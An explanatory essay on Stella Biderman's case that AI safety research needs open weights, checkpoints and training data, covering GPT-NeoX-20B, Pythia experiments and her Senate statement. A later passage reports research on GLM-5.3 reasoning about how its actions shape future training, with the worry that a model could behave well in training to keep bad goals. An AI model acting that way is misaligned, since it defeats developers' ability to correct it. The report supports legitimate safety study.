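# Stella Biderman's case that AI safety research needs open models

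## How the argument began: EleutherAI and GPT-NeoX-20B

Stella Biderman is a machine learning researcher and the executive director of EleutherAI, a nonprofit institute that builds and studies language models in public. She argues that people outside the big AI companies can properly study, align and audit these models only if they have access to the models, the training data and the copies saved during training. Her Simon & Schuster author page also lists a post at the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton and degrees in mathematics, philosophy and computer science. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI in July 2020 on a public server on the chat platform Discord, where it still mainly operates. The institute says it has 15 full- and part-time staff, plus volunteers.

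A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developer starts with random numbers, feeds the program text in batches, and after each batch adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the predictions. These numbers are the model's weights, and anyone who has them can run, inspect and alter the model. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved partway through training. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) report in *GPT-NeoX-20B* that EleutherAI's best-known model has 20 billion weights and was trained for 150,000 steps, with about 3.15 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per step. They offered researchers checkpoints saved every 1,000 steps, or roughly every three billion tokens.

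Outsiders can use a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020, only by sending text through the developer's interface and reading the output. Anyone can download the final weights of an open-weight model, even if the developer releases nothing else. A fully open model also comes with its training data and code, and usually its checkpoints. GPT-NeoX-20B was fully open, and EleutherAI had already published its training text, a collection of more than 825 gibibytes called the Pile. The argument refers repeatedly to two groups: interpretability researchers, who try to work out how a model's internal computation produces its behaviour, and alignment researchers, who try to get AI systems to pursue what their developers and users intend.

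### A copy of GPT-3

EleutherAI began as an attempt to copy GPT-3, and its members have given different reasons for it, each of which was probably true of at least one of them. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) recall in *EleutherAI*, a paper Biderman co-wrote, that they wanted a comparable model open to public study so that nobody could hide its dangers. In a lighter retrospective that EleutherAI (2021) published on its first birthday, Leahy, Gao, Biderman and Eric Hallahan describe a tinkering project for a few bored nerds, and later call safety research a primary motive from the start. Biderman's personal note in the same piece is about the pleasure of hard technical problems and does not mention safety. She said on a podcast in 2023 that they trained models "mostly because we wanted to study them", according to *Lessons from Stella Biderman*, a third-party collection of her remarks.

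By July 2021 EleutherAI had set out its reasons in a short post, *Why Release a Large Language Model?* It first argued that some safety research needs a large trained model, and that interpretability research needs access to the model itself, not just its answers. Small models would not be enough because some abilities appear only at scale, such as few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a handful of examples in its prompt. EleutherAI also argued that findings on a 2021 model would still matter later, because the first AI able to transform the world might be a scaled-up transformer (the design behind GPT-3) with no radically new insight added.

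In the post, EleutherAI also pointed out that GPT-3 already existed and no catastrophe had followed. It was therefore confident that models of that size could not end the world, and that researchers had time to work before truly dangerous ones arrived. This argument is reasonable for catastrophe but weaker for ordinary misuse, because OpenAI had kept GPT-3 behind an interface it controlled. An uneventful year under those conditions is thin evidence about what would happen if anyone could run the same model on their own computer.

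EleutherAI also thought that secrecy had already failed. In its view, OpenAI had done more than 99% of the damage when it published the GPT-3 paper, which showed that a simple method works if one spends enough on it. OpenAI itself estimated its lead over imitators at about six months at best, and EleutherAI could list six comparable efforts by other well-funded developers. EleutherAI also guessed that the most dangerous 1% of actors would cause more than 99% of the harm, and thought it futile to try to keep the technology from them. The post doesn't derive either percentage, and both simply mean "nearly all".

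The rest of the post deals with propaganda. EleutherAI argued that troll farms and recommendation algorithms already spread it cheaply. It also argued that a company could put its model behind a paid interface and claim credit for safety while giving up almost nothing. It thought the better course was to study the attacks and build defences, just as people had dealt with faked photographs without banning Photoshop.

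EleutherAI would not release a model of unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion weights, because no one could know what it might do. That is about 5,700 times the size of GPT-3, so the example set no practical boundary. Secrecy could still be effective for such a model because nobody else would have one. The argument for release therefore covers only copies of what several well-funded developers already have, and does not justify release by a developer that is ahead of the rest.

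The claim that safety research needs access to model weights does not by itself justify releasing them publicly, because a developer could share them only with vetted researchers. The argument for extending access to everyone depends on the claim that secrecy fails, which is the more contestable of the two.

### The GPT-NeoX-20B paper

EleutherAI had hoped to train a model as large as GPT-3. After a global chip shortage, it settled for one about a ninth of the size, which it trained on 96 processors from the cloud company CoreWeave. It released the weights of this model, GPT-NeoX-20B, on 9 February 2022. GPT-NeoX-20B was then the largest dense language model (one that uses all its weights for every token) that anyone could download, but only the thirteenth largest in existence. The largest models had more than 500 billion weights.

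Black and colleagues call the release their paper's most important contribution and defend it in section 5.4. They argue that giving ethics and alignment researchers access will prevent harm, and cite seven works that earlier public releases had made possible. This is the firmest part of the case because the research already exists. It includes measurements by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues of how much training text models memorise, and a method by Kevin Meng and colleagues for locating and editing a fact inside a model.

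They also point out that opponents of release want other people to give up language models but do not propose to do so themselves. They argue that the companies and governments that can afford to train such models are far more likely to do large-scale harm with them than "a random individual". That may be true, but they do not compare these organizations with everyone who might download the model, which is the comparison that matters.

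"GPT-NeoX-20B: An Open-Source Autoregressive Language Model" says that wide access to models also requires wide access to computing infrastructure, because downloading a model is not enough to use it. Running GPT-NeoX-20B took two top-end gaming graphics cards or one workstation card, and fine-tuning it (training it further on new data) required much more hardware.

Appendix C divides the researchers who benefit into two schools. AI ethics researchers, discussed under the heading "The Necessity of Model Access for AI Ethics", study the effects of present technology. Alignment researchers, discussed under "The Usefulness of Large Language Models in Alignment", are concerned with future systems of human or superhuman intelligence.

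On ethics, Black and colleagues make the claim as strongly as their heading does. They write that meaningful independent evaluation is impossible because a few companies train the large models and restrict access to them. GPT-3 was the only larger model the public could use at all, but it cost money and its training data was private. The paper's arithmetic results illustrate the problem. Yasaman Razeghi and colleagues had found that GPT-J, an earlier EleutherAI model, did better on equations that appeared often in the Pile, which suggests that it was partly remembering answers. Black and colleagues expected the same of GPT-3 and the FairSeq models, a rival family, but could not check because neither developer had released its training data. The FairSeq weights were public, but that made those models no easier to check for this than GPT-3.

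On alignment the authors are more modest. "GPT-NeoX-20B itself is not the system we need to align," they write; they hoped that it would serve as a public test bed for results that might carry over. They list five lines of work:

- Mechanistic interpretability, which means reverse-engineering a trained model's computation, partly in the hope of catching deceptive algorithms before they cause failures.
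- Language models as reward models, meaning the judges whose scores steer another system's training. A model that has learned to predict human writing may have picked up a usable representation of human values.
- Natural language transparency. Researchers prompt or fine-tune a model to split a problem into steps or write out an internal monologue. The authors warn that the monologue can come apart from the actual decision process.
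- Simulated agents. Given a story about a character with a goal, a model will predict what the character does next, and researchers could test whether such characters are less prone to seek power than systems that maximise a goal directly.
- Tools for alignment research itself, from brainstorming to drafting papers for people to review.

Only interpretability plainly requires the weights. Work on reward models requires at least the ability to retrain the model. Researchers could do much of the rest by typing prompts into a closed model, and the paper's own example of a tool, OpenAI's coding model Codex, was closed. "Usefulness" is therefore the right word. This claim differs from the one about ethics because it concerns language models as research material and does not specify who holds them. The paper's introduction still makes the stronger claim that open access is "critical" to research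 in AI safety and interpretability.

The paper is also calmer in tone than the 2021 post, though the worry is much the same. In the post, EleutherAI called AI safety one of the most important problems to work on, if not the most important, and asked whether models of GPT-3's size were "world-endingly dangerous". The paper refers instead to deceptive algorithms and superhuman systems.

### How much of this was Biderman's

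Biderman was one of the paper's three lead authors, and its list of contributions names her as lead scientist and project manager. It credits the alignment discussion to Gao, Leahy, Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell. Biderman's credit under broader impacts, shared with Hallahan, is for the pages on energy use and carbon emissions. The list names nobody for the defence of the release in section 5.4. The paper's bibliography gives Leahy as sole author of the 2021 post.

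Black and colleagues cite Leahy's post and a 2021 essay by Leahy and Biderman for the claim that the decisive knowledge was that scaling worked at all. It is fair to describe Biderman as a signatory of the early argument and one of its developers, but not to quote its alignment passages as her words.

Biderman took over making the argument soon afterwards. In its second retrospective, EleutherAI describes a lull after the release, when many of its leaders took jobs elsewhere. Leahy founded Conjecture, an alignment company that was more guarded about publishing, and Gao went to OpenAI. Biderman turned down offers from language model companies and spent the summer of 2022 planning to rebuild the group as a nonprofit. *The View from 30,000 Feet* announced the new institute in 2023 and named Biderman, Curtis Huebner and Shivanshu Purohit as its leaders, with Leahy on the board. Biderman later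 made the case for open research to the US Senate in *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*.

### Does release speed up capabilities research?

People who worry about advanced AI objected that, even if no criminal ever used the model, someone trying to build a more powerful one could do anything with freely available weights that an alignment researcher could. If alignment needs time, anything that speeds up capabilities research is a drawback. Black and colleagues accept that this risk exists, and note that even their idea of automating alignment research carries it.

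They answer that the help goes mostly to people without strong models of their own. The organisations pushing capabilities hardest already had stronger models. The most valuable knowledge, that scaling worked, was public, and many groups had managed the engineering within two years. Small labs and independent researchers had no such model. Inside the large organisations, far fewer people worked on ethics and alignment than on new capabilities. EleutherAI told critics that its models were far behind the frontier, and that there was a significant chance that any alignment research likely to carry over to human-level AI needed access to large language models.

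The argument's weak point is that "people with less funding" is a much larger group than "safety researchers". EleutherAI announced the model a week before it released the weights, and in the meantime directed interested people to a new service run by CoreWeave and the startup Anlatan. Commercial users were among those seeking access from the first day.

An outside analyst later used case studies of GPT-3's imitators to try to estimate how much publication decisions sped up or delayed the copying of the model. Two of the imitators, Meta's OPT-175B and the BigScience research collaboration's BLOOM, matched GPT-3 in size and came out in 2022. The estimates are one person's best guesses, with 90% ranges.

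| Publication decision | Estimated effect | Range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI publishes GPT-3's training settings (it did) | GPT-NeoX-20B finished 2 weeks sooner | 0 to 6 weeks |
| OpenAI publishes GPT-3's training code (it did not) | GPT-NeoX-20B finished 2 months sooner | 1 to 6 months |
| The same, for a richer imitator | OPT-175B finished 2 weeks sooner | 1 to 6 weeks |
| Others publish no large enough dataset or data-processing code | GPT-NeoX-20B delayed by 4 weeks | 1 to 10 weeks |
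| Wider access to OPT-175B and BLOOM | Performance on practical tasks advances half a month sooner | 0 to 2 months |

The guesses support the point that matters most to EleutherAI, that weights a generation behind the frontier barely help the leaders, whose progress depends on computing power, data and engineers. They give less support to the claim that secrecy is futile. Two months for the missing code and one for the missing data are real delays in a project that took about fourteen months, and the public waited two years for a downloadable model of GPT-3's size. Secrecy slowed volunteers much more than it slowed Meta, which is close to EleutherAI's complaint.

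All of this holds only for a developer well behind the leaders. Black and colleagues acknowledge that their argument "hinges crucially on the particular circumstances of this release", and they ask anyone else with a powerful model to think carefully about what to release, how and when. That October, under the heading "Not Everything Should Be Public", Phang and colleagues, including Biderman, made the related admission that EleutherAI could weigh each major release but could not screen every conversation on an open server, where it relied on community norms.

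By the end of 2022, five public language models were larger than GPT-NeoX-20B and two more were the same size, and EleutherAI concluded that researchers no longer depended on it for models to study. It had also promised GPT-NeoX-20B's checkpoints, the partially trained copies of the model, to anyone who asked, but by the time of its second retrospective it had received "zero serious requests". Researchers showed more interest in Pythia, a suite of models that EleutherAI designed for studying training and released in December 2022. Two papers cited it within a week.

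## What weights, checkpoints and training data let researchers do

Outsiders may be able to prompt a language model, download its final weights, download its checkpoints, look up its training text in the order the developer used it, or rerun part of the training with something changed. Each additional kind of access lets them answer new questions. Public debate about open models is mostly about final weights, but Biderman asks for all of these kinds of access, and her most distinctive arguments concern the checkpoints and the data.

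### From prompting to retraining

With prompts alone, researchers can measure how a model behaves, such as how often it gives dangerous instructions or whether its career advice changes when the user mentions being a woman. This covers a large part of safety testing. Prompts can also reveal facts about training. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) reports that EleutherAI extracted passages from Jurassic-1, a closed commercial model, through its interface and discovered that it had been trained on the Pile, which the developers privately confirmed. But if a thousand prompts draw out no dangerous answer, the next one still might, and the tester cannot tell from the output alone why the model refused.

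Researchers who have a model's final weights can look inside the model for the cause of an answer and alter it to see what changes. For example, an auditor might want to know whether a model that ranks job applicants relies on gender. An auditor who can only query the model can delete names and pronouns from the applications, but the model may still infer gender from a hobby or a school. With the weights, the auditor can instead delete the information about gender from the model's internal representation and see whether the ranking changes. Biderman and other researchers at EleutherAI published a method for this called LEACE. It removes a concept so that no linear classifier, a simple kind of detector, can recover it, though a more complex detector might.

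A model's final weights do not show how its behavior developed during training. If testers find that a model hides its mistakes, the habit may have come from pretraining, the long first phase in which the model learns to predict text, or from reinforcement learning, a later phase in which the developer rewards good answers. The remedy would depend on which phase produced the habit. With checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, researchers can run the same test on each copy to find out when the habit appeared and whether it appeared suddenly.

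To find out what caused a behaviour, researchers need to know both when it appeared and which text the model processed just before, so they need the training data and its order. The data without the order is enough for some purposes, such as checking whether a model that does well on a test had already seen the answers. Weights are little help with that check, as the case of the FairSeq models showed.

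With only the weights, checkpoints and training data, researchers can observe that a text in the data is correlated with a model's behaviour. To find out whether the text caused the behaviour, they have to change the data and retrain the model from a checkpoint. This requires the training code and the optimizer state, which contains running averages that the training algorithm uses to calculate how far to adjust each weight. Researchers who can retrain a model can also test safety measures that change the training data, as EleutherAI and others did in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) when they removed material on dangerous biology.

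For most models that people call open, developers release only the final weights. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) puts Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi in this group. He counts Pythia and the Ai2 research institute's OLMo as fully open. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable open releases and finds that none included the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. With only the final weights, researchers can use LEACE but could not have run any of the experiments for which EleutherAI designed Pythia.

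### Pythia

EleutherAI trained 16 Pythia models, two at each of eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion weights. It trained one set of eight on the Pile and the other on a copy without near-duplicate passages. Within each set, every model processed the same text in the same order, so researchers can rule out different data as the reason two sizes behave differently. The team put consistency ahead of performance and expected the models to do worse as a result, but they did about as well as Meta's OPT models of the same size.

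Each training step covered 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens, and the full 143,000 steps covered about 300 billion. EleutherAI saved each model before training began and after every 1,000 steps, for 144 checkpoints, and added ten more at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512. That makes 154 checkpoints per model and 2,464 for the suite. By comparison, some models in the OPT suite had only two public checkpoints, and some in BLOOM had eight. EleutherAI also released a script that reconstructs the contents of every batch, so a researcher who sees a change between two checkpoints 1,000 steps apart can read the roughly two billion tokens the model trained on in between.

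Biderman and colleagues demonstrated the suite with three case studies. In one, they tested whether the pronouns in training text cause gender bias. They restarted training four models from 21 billion tokens before the end, with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones in the remaining 7% of the data. They also did this with the 1.4-billion-weight model from 63 billion tokens before the end, which changed the pronouns in the last 21% of the data. They kept everything else the same, including the order of the text.

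The researchers then gave the models two bias tests. WinoBias measures whether a model matches pronouns to stereotypical occupations. Stereotyped answers became less common at every model size, and the largest retrained model, with 6.9 billion weights, went from favouring the stereotype to favouring its opposite. Bias also fell on CrowS-Pairs, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to a stereotyped sentence and a less stereotyped one. But those scores fluctuated during training, and the researchers could not tell whether the model or the test was unstable. General language performance barely declined.

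Both tests were designed for other kinds of model, and a model that favours the opposite stereotype is still biased. But the experiment is good evidence of cause. Two models trained on different datasets would have differed in many other ways, any of which could have produced the result. The experiment also needed more access than the other case studies: a checkpoint with its optimizer state, the exact remaining data in order, and the training code.

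Another case study was about memorisation, which matters because a model that memorises private text may repeat it to strangers. Several of the researchers expected models to memorise text seen late in training best, because the models would have had less time to absorb it into their general representation of language. If so, a developer could protect sensitive passages by moving them earlier in training. The researchers prompted the model with the first 32 tokens of each training sequence and counted the sequence as memorised if the model produced the next 32 exactly. They chose that length more or less arbitrarily, since trying every reasonable length would have taken about as much computing as retraining all the models.

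They then counted the memorised sequences in successive batches and compared the counts with a Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen at random at a steady average rate. The counts for the 12-billion-weight model fit the distribution extremely closely. Memorised sequences were no more common near the end of training than near the beginning, so reordering the data would not protect any of it from being memorised. They still suggest putting sensitive text first, because the developer can then catch the problem in a half-trained model. The study needed the model's weights and the training data in the order the model saw it, but did not strictly need intermediate checkpoints.

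The remaining study followed up Razeghi's finding that the finished GPT-J model was more accurate with numbers that appeared often in its training data. Biderman and colleagues asked when in training this pattern begins, and in which model sizes. They tested the models on adding and multiplying a number from 0 to 99 and another from 1 to 50, and on questions from a trivia collection. At each checkpoint, they compared accuracy with how often the relevant numbers or names had appeared in the text processed so far.

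After step 65,000, or about 136 billion tokens and 45% of the way through training, models with at least 2.8 billion weights began to do better on terms that were frequent in the training data. Earlier checkpoints did not show this pattern, and smaller models mostly never did. In multiplication, the gap between the most frequent tenth of numbers and the least frequent tenth kept widening. The authors call the shift a phase change, but part of it may have a simpler explanation. Models with under a billion weights got hardly any answers right, even with 16 worked examples in the prompt, so they had little room to do better on frequent terms.

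The study required checkpoints, ordered data and models in a range of sizes. A developer can use its results to estimate whether a model of a given size will know a fact, by counting how often the fact occurs in the training data. The same count might help predict whether a model will know something dangerous, although the study did not test this.

In *Open source AI* (2023), an episode of The Changelog podcast, Biderman said that most interpretability research was "focused on final trained models as pre-existing artifacts". As someone who trains models, she wanted to know which decisions give a model a property or prevent it. To trace this data point by data point, she said, "you need to be able to basically fully reproduce the training", at least in principle. She said that anyone who resumed a Pythia training run from a checkpoint would end up with exactly the same model.

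She also told the podcast that it "matters a lot" what a model processes early and what it processes late. This fits poorly with her own memorisation result, in which the order made almost no difference. The order may still matter for other properties, such as bias, and researchers could not have tested its effects without knowing it. Others have since also complained that the field focuses too much on finished models, including the researcher Naomi Saphra, whom Quanta Magazine profiled in *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025).

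### Is the access necessary?

The best evidence on what researchers do with weights is *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The team chose eight families of open-weight models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3, and reviewed up to 100 of the most cited papers mentioning each family. Of 557 papers, 258 used a model in a way that required its weights. If papers that came up under more than one family are counted once, the figure is 242 of 516. The team also examined 137 papers that used closed models for comparison.

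They sorted all this work into eight kinds of use:

| Kind of use | Does it need the weights? |
|---|---|
| Prompting | No |
| Fine-tuning; examining the model's internals | Mostly: some interfaces offer a limited version |
| Continued pretraining; compression; combining models; modifying them; hardware benchmarking | Yes |

The papers on closed models relied almost entirely on prompting. This supports Biderman's claim about interpretability, which depends on examining a model's internals. However, the sample cannot show how much AI research needs weights, because Miller and colleagues searched for papers that needed them. Most of the papers they listed are not safety research. Compressing a model or timing it on a chip is useful, but nobody would release a risky model to make that research possible. The study covers only weights, so it provides no evidence for the claims about checkpoints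 and data.

Miller and colleagues also concede that developers of closed models could in theory offer much more through their interfaces, and say these developers hold back to protect their intellectual property and revenue. Much of this work therefore requires downloadable weights given what companies now offer, but a company could offer more at any time, or grant mediated access to selected outsiders. The Pythia paper notes that most earlier research on how models change during training used private models or checkpoints, so such work was possible without public release.

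Biderman's own figures also make it harder to call open models "necessary". She told The Changelog that the Pythia project had cost less than $800,000, and that dozens of universities and thousands of companies could afford to train large language models. A rich university that wanted checkpoints could therefore make its own, as some earlier memorisation researchers had done without releasing them. Public release saves other researchers that expense and lets them check each other's results on the same models. Those are good reasons to publish a suite like Pythia, but they don't make publishing it necessary. The argument is much stronger for the most capable (frontier) models, because no university can afford to train a copy and outsiders have to work with whatever the developer provides.

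### Do the findings carry over to frontier models?

But the Pythia models are far behind the frontier in size and training data. *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report, describes a Chinese open-weight model with 744 billion weights, trained on 28.5 trillion tokens of text. That is 62 times as many weights as the largest Pythia model and 95 times as much text, although GLM-5 uses only a fraction of its weights on any one token. If large models work differently from small ones, safety researchers may learn little about the systems that worry them from careful experiments on small models.

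Biderman's own research partly supports this objection. Someone who studied only Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights would have concluded that term frequency hardly matters, which is wrong for the next size up. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023), she and others at EleutherAI tried to predict which sequences a large model would memorise before it finished training. Partly trained copies of the same model predicted this better than fully trained smaller models. This is a strong reason to release the checkpoints of large models, but it gives little support for relying on small models as substitutes. The pronoun experiment is more encouraging about small models, because changing the pronouns pushed bias in the same direction at every size.

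The objection is now much weaker for research that needs only final weights. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched each of the best open-weight models on a combined index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research institute, uses a different index and puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

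These may be underestimates. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. Benchmarks can also overstate how well open-weight models perform. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. Still, researchers who want to examine a model's internals can now download one that would have been at or near the public frontier earlier in the same year. Running it can be harder, because the memory requirements can be large. At one byte per weight, GLM-5's weights alone take up 744 gigabytes. Most models in the Georgetown sample had between 7 and 70 billion weights, which a single processor or a small cluster can handle.

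Models released with their checkpoints and training data have not caught up in the same way and are still well behind the frontier. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) shows why this matters. It studies GLM-5.3, an open-weight successor to GLM-5. While reviewing transcripts of standard behavioural tests for Apollo Research, a safety organisation, Højmark and Newman noticed that the model occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions might affect later training. For example, it sometimes considered that a bad action now could be reinforced and become more likely in future.

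Højmark and Newman call this update-aware reasoning. In their examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting what it took to be its developer's goals. They worry that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training, so that training does not change those goals, and then act on them afterwards.

The study only partly supports the case for open weights, because the discovery came from reading transcripts, which requires only running the model and seeing its reasoning. Open weights help because anyone can download GLM-5.3 and see all of its reasoning, whereas the developer of a closed model can choose to show only a summary. But that developer could also provide the full reasoning through an interface.

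Final weights are not enough to show where the reasoning came from. Højmark and Newman guess that it developed during reinforcement learning from two other habits, reasoning about whether one is in a test and working out what the training process will reward. To check, a researcher would want copies of the model from different stages of reinforcement learning and records of its attempts at the training tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, has not disclosed the data specific to the model. The Pythia models cannot substitute for it, because EleutherAI did not train them with reinforcement learning.

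Developers can look at this stage in their own models. OpenAI reports that by the end of one such training run, it saw reasoning about tests and rewards so elaborate that staff struggled to tell whether the model believed it was in training. A closed model and an open-weight one showed related habits, which is modest evidence that findings carry over between models of roughly the same generation. Outsiders still have a finished model and little idea of how it came about, which is the position Biderman described in 2023. Højmark and Newman, who were not arguing for open models, likewise want researchers to study such reasoning throughout training and not just at the final checkpoint. They urge any developer that finds it during training to say so publicly.

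## Why she says concentration in a few companies slows safety research

A model's developer decides whether outsiders ever see its checkpoints or training records. Biderman explained why this worried her in a written statement for the US Senate's AI Insight Forum, a series of nine private meetings that Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and three other senators held with invited experts. The statement is undated, but Sen. Schumer's office lists it with the papers for the second forum in *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, and Gabby Miller (2023) dates that forum to 24 October 2023 in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*.

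The forum that day was about innovation, while a separate one in December covered risk, and Biderman was not on the guest list for that one. Much of her statement is therefore about research funding and American leadership, with the safety argument scattered through it.

### The safety argument

Biderman's first objection, as in the GPT-NeoX-20B paper, is about who can examine AI systems. She told the senators that society cannot let these systems spread widely while they remain "inscrutable" to everyone but their developers and "company-approved outside audits". She doesn't explain what is wrong with an approved auditor, but the likely reason is that the company chooses the auditor, decides what the auditor may see, and may also have a say in what the auditor publishes.

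Researchers without that approval can still prompt a closed model, but they need an account. Biderman says that companies "regularly suspend accounts" of researchers who test their models' limits. This is plausible, since someone probing for dangerous answers looks much like someone who wants them. But she names no case, and her only link in this passage is to a Reuters story about Google changing its oversight of research after an internal revolt. That story is about a company's power over its own scientists, which also results from concentration but is not the effect she describes.

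She also says outsiders need a model's training data to tell whether it is producing something new or repeating its training text. They need the same data to answer questions such as whether a model can work out scientific facts that the text never states. Removing dangerous text from the data does little for safety if the model can deduce what is missing.

The last step in Biderman's argument is about checking results. She says that different papers report different scores for the same model on the same benchmark. In her view, the only solution is to publish the evaluation code, the training data and the experimental setup, "which means open source". That goes too far, because two teams can get matching scores from a closed model without the training data if they share their prompts and scoring code.

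Researchers do need the model to stay available, though. Biderman's best example, from elsewhere in the statement, is Baldur, a system for formal mathematical reasoning that Google built with several academics. When the project ended, the academics lost access to Baldur and could no longer rerun their own experiments.

### What "just hidden" means

One of the statement's headings is "Closed Models are not Safe: Their Dangers are Just Hidden". Biderman argues that the safety filters on commercial models are "much better at making models look safe than actually be safe". A filter blocks or rewrites requests or answers but doesn't change the model, so anyone who gets around the filter has access to the same abilities. She links to a New Scientist report that OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 added "Black" or "female" to some users' prompts. This could make the pictures more varied without changing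 what the model had learned.

She makes a similar point about products that claim to detect AI-written text. She says experts knew that nobody could do this reliably, but found it hard to argue against the private tools because they could not examine them.

These examples do not fully support the heading. Outsiders found that the filters were weak by prompting closed models, so that danger was not hidden for long. But the cause stays hidden, because outsiders cannot see what the model learned, from which data, or whether a patch changed any of it. None of this shows that closed models are more dangerous than open ones. Publishing the weights would let researchers study a fault but would not remove it.

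### Innovation and national competition

The rest of Biderman's case has little to do with safety. She says that open researchers have always driven innovation in AI, and that companies waste useful models by keeping them private. Her main example is Minerva, a mathematics model that Google developed in June 2022 but did not let mathematicians use. After she told a National Academies workshop that EleutherAI was reproducing it, a dozen academics came up to thank her.

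She also warns that the United States is falling behind. Of the five largest publicly released language models at the time, only the smallest came from the US. No American university had trained a language model with 20 billion weights or more, while five academic institutions in France, China and the United Arab Emirates had. She credits governments that bought computing power for their universities.

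These would be reasonable arguments for science funding even if AI posed no risk. They may conflict with the safety argument, because universities with the means to train large models can also do capabilities research. Biderman does not discuss this in the statement. The two arguments share one practical point, that outsiders cannot study large models without large computers.

### What she asked for

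Biderman's first request was that the senators support more Department of Energy spending on AI research and fund the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a planned national pool of computing and data for researchers. EleutherAI had an interest in this public support. With the research institute Mila and the nonprofit LAION, it held what she called the only major grant for advancing AI on the government's largest supercomputer. But she presented the lack of other such grants as a problem, and wanted other groups to have the same chance.

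The funding requested for NAIRR was small by industry standards. In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the US telecommunications agency NTIA compared the request, $2.6 billion over six years, with the more than $7 billion that Meta expected to spend on AI processors in 2024 alone.

Biderman most wanted the senators to remember her request for legal clarity on copyright and AI training. The request follows from her view that "all incentives point towards making less open systems". A developer that publishes its training data shows authors and publishers what it copied, which makes it easier to sue. Keeping the data secret avoids much of that risk and loses the developer little, because disclosure mostly benefits researchers, auditors and the public. Biderman said that every month she spoke to another organisation that wanted to be more open but feared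 the legal uncertainty. She noted that even companies that released their final weights were disclosing less about training.

"All incentives" is too strong a claim about releasing weights. NTIA points out that a company may release a model to get others to build on its technology, improve it for free and help make it the standard. A company can get those benefits without publishing the data, so her explanation holds up well for data. It also fits Mozilla's finding that even notable open releases leave out the required account of their data.

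Clarifying copyright law might not be enough to make developers disclose their training data, however. If Congress or the courts established that training on copyrighted text without permission is illegal, developers would have even more reason to hide what they had used. Biderman partly anticipates this by asking that any new rule recognise that researchers and auditors need access to training data.

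Her requests would help outsiders build and study their own models, but would not make the closed models any easier to understand. She did not ask for a law requiring companies to open their models, or for protection for researchers whose accounts companies suspend.

### EleutherAI's comment and NTIA's answer

A week after the forum, President Biden ordered a government review of powerful open-weight models. NTIA asked for public comments in February 2024 and received 332 (NTIA, 2024). EleutherAI filed its comment as an institution, so the wording is not necessarily Biderman's.

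According to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC*, EleutherAI warned that restricting open-weight models would have significant drawbacks and comparatively little benefit. It argued that people who deploy a model need to be able to study its internal behaviour and check its training data for signs that it is unsafe for their purpose. In another passage of the filing, which NTIA quotes in its notes, EleutherAI says open weights let more people work on model safety than "the small number" at industry labs.

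EleutherAI also gave an example from inside a big company. Carlini and colleagues, who included researchers at Google, wrote in an early version of their study of memorisation that it "would not have been possible" without EleutherAI's public data and models. Google had plenty of its own data and models, so its researchers presumably needed EleutherAI's because they lacked permission to study Google's or to publish the results. This is better evidence for Biderman's point about company control than anything she gave the Senate.

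NTIA published its conclusions in July 2024. It agreed with much of this, but went further than Biderman on closed models:

| Issue | Biderman or EleutherAI | NTIA |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting the release of weights | Costly, with little benefit | No restrictions for now, but keep the option |
| Computing power and funding | More Energy Department money; fund NAIRR | Research grants, and priority for safety research in programmes like NAIRR |
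| Copyright and training data | Legal clarity that protects research access | Notes that the Copyright Office is studying the question |
| Closed models | Company-approved audits are not enough | Independent or government audits, compulsory where appropriate; access for independent researchers |

NTIA accepted that open weights "can propel AI safety research", and cited EleutherAI's LEACE method as an example. It judged that most useful testing requires access to weights, but that the most thorough testing requires more than that, which is close to Biderman's position. It was less sure than EleutherAI about whether to restrict release, because it found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out in future.

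NTIA also doubted that open weights would do much to reduce concentration. Training an advanced model takes so much computing power that a few companies would probably stay ahead. It worried that open releases might make the market look more competitive than it was, while the same companies still controlled most of the computers and skilled staff.

In a footnote, NTIA quotes two commenters who thought public release was not the only way to get the research benefits. The think tank RAND recommended "structured access", which limits who can use a model and how they can use it. Anthony Barrett favoured protected access for independent researchers.

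### Could mediated access do the job?

OpenMined, in its *Written Statement for the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, described a broad consensus among policymakers, companies and experts that outsiders need to verify AI systems' safety. The disagreement is over what access they should get. With mediated access, a developer might let vetted researchers work with the weights on its own machines, or show them internal records in confidence. A generous arrangement could offer everything that a fully open release does, but the company would still decide who gets access, unless that were set by law.

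Baldur, the mathematics system in Biderman's statement, shows how restricted access can hinder research. Even the academics who helped build it could use the model only until the project ended. Google never let anyone else outside the company use it, so no second group could check the academics' findings.

Better terms could fix this. A developer could promise access for a fixed number of years, let a second group check the first group's results, and allow both to publish without its approval. But it has little reason to offer these terms unprompted, because it would risk embarrassment while others got most of the benefit. Biderman's point about incentives applies to mediated access as well as to training data.

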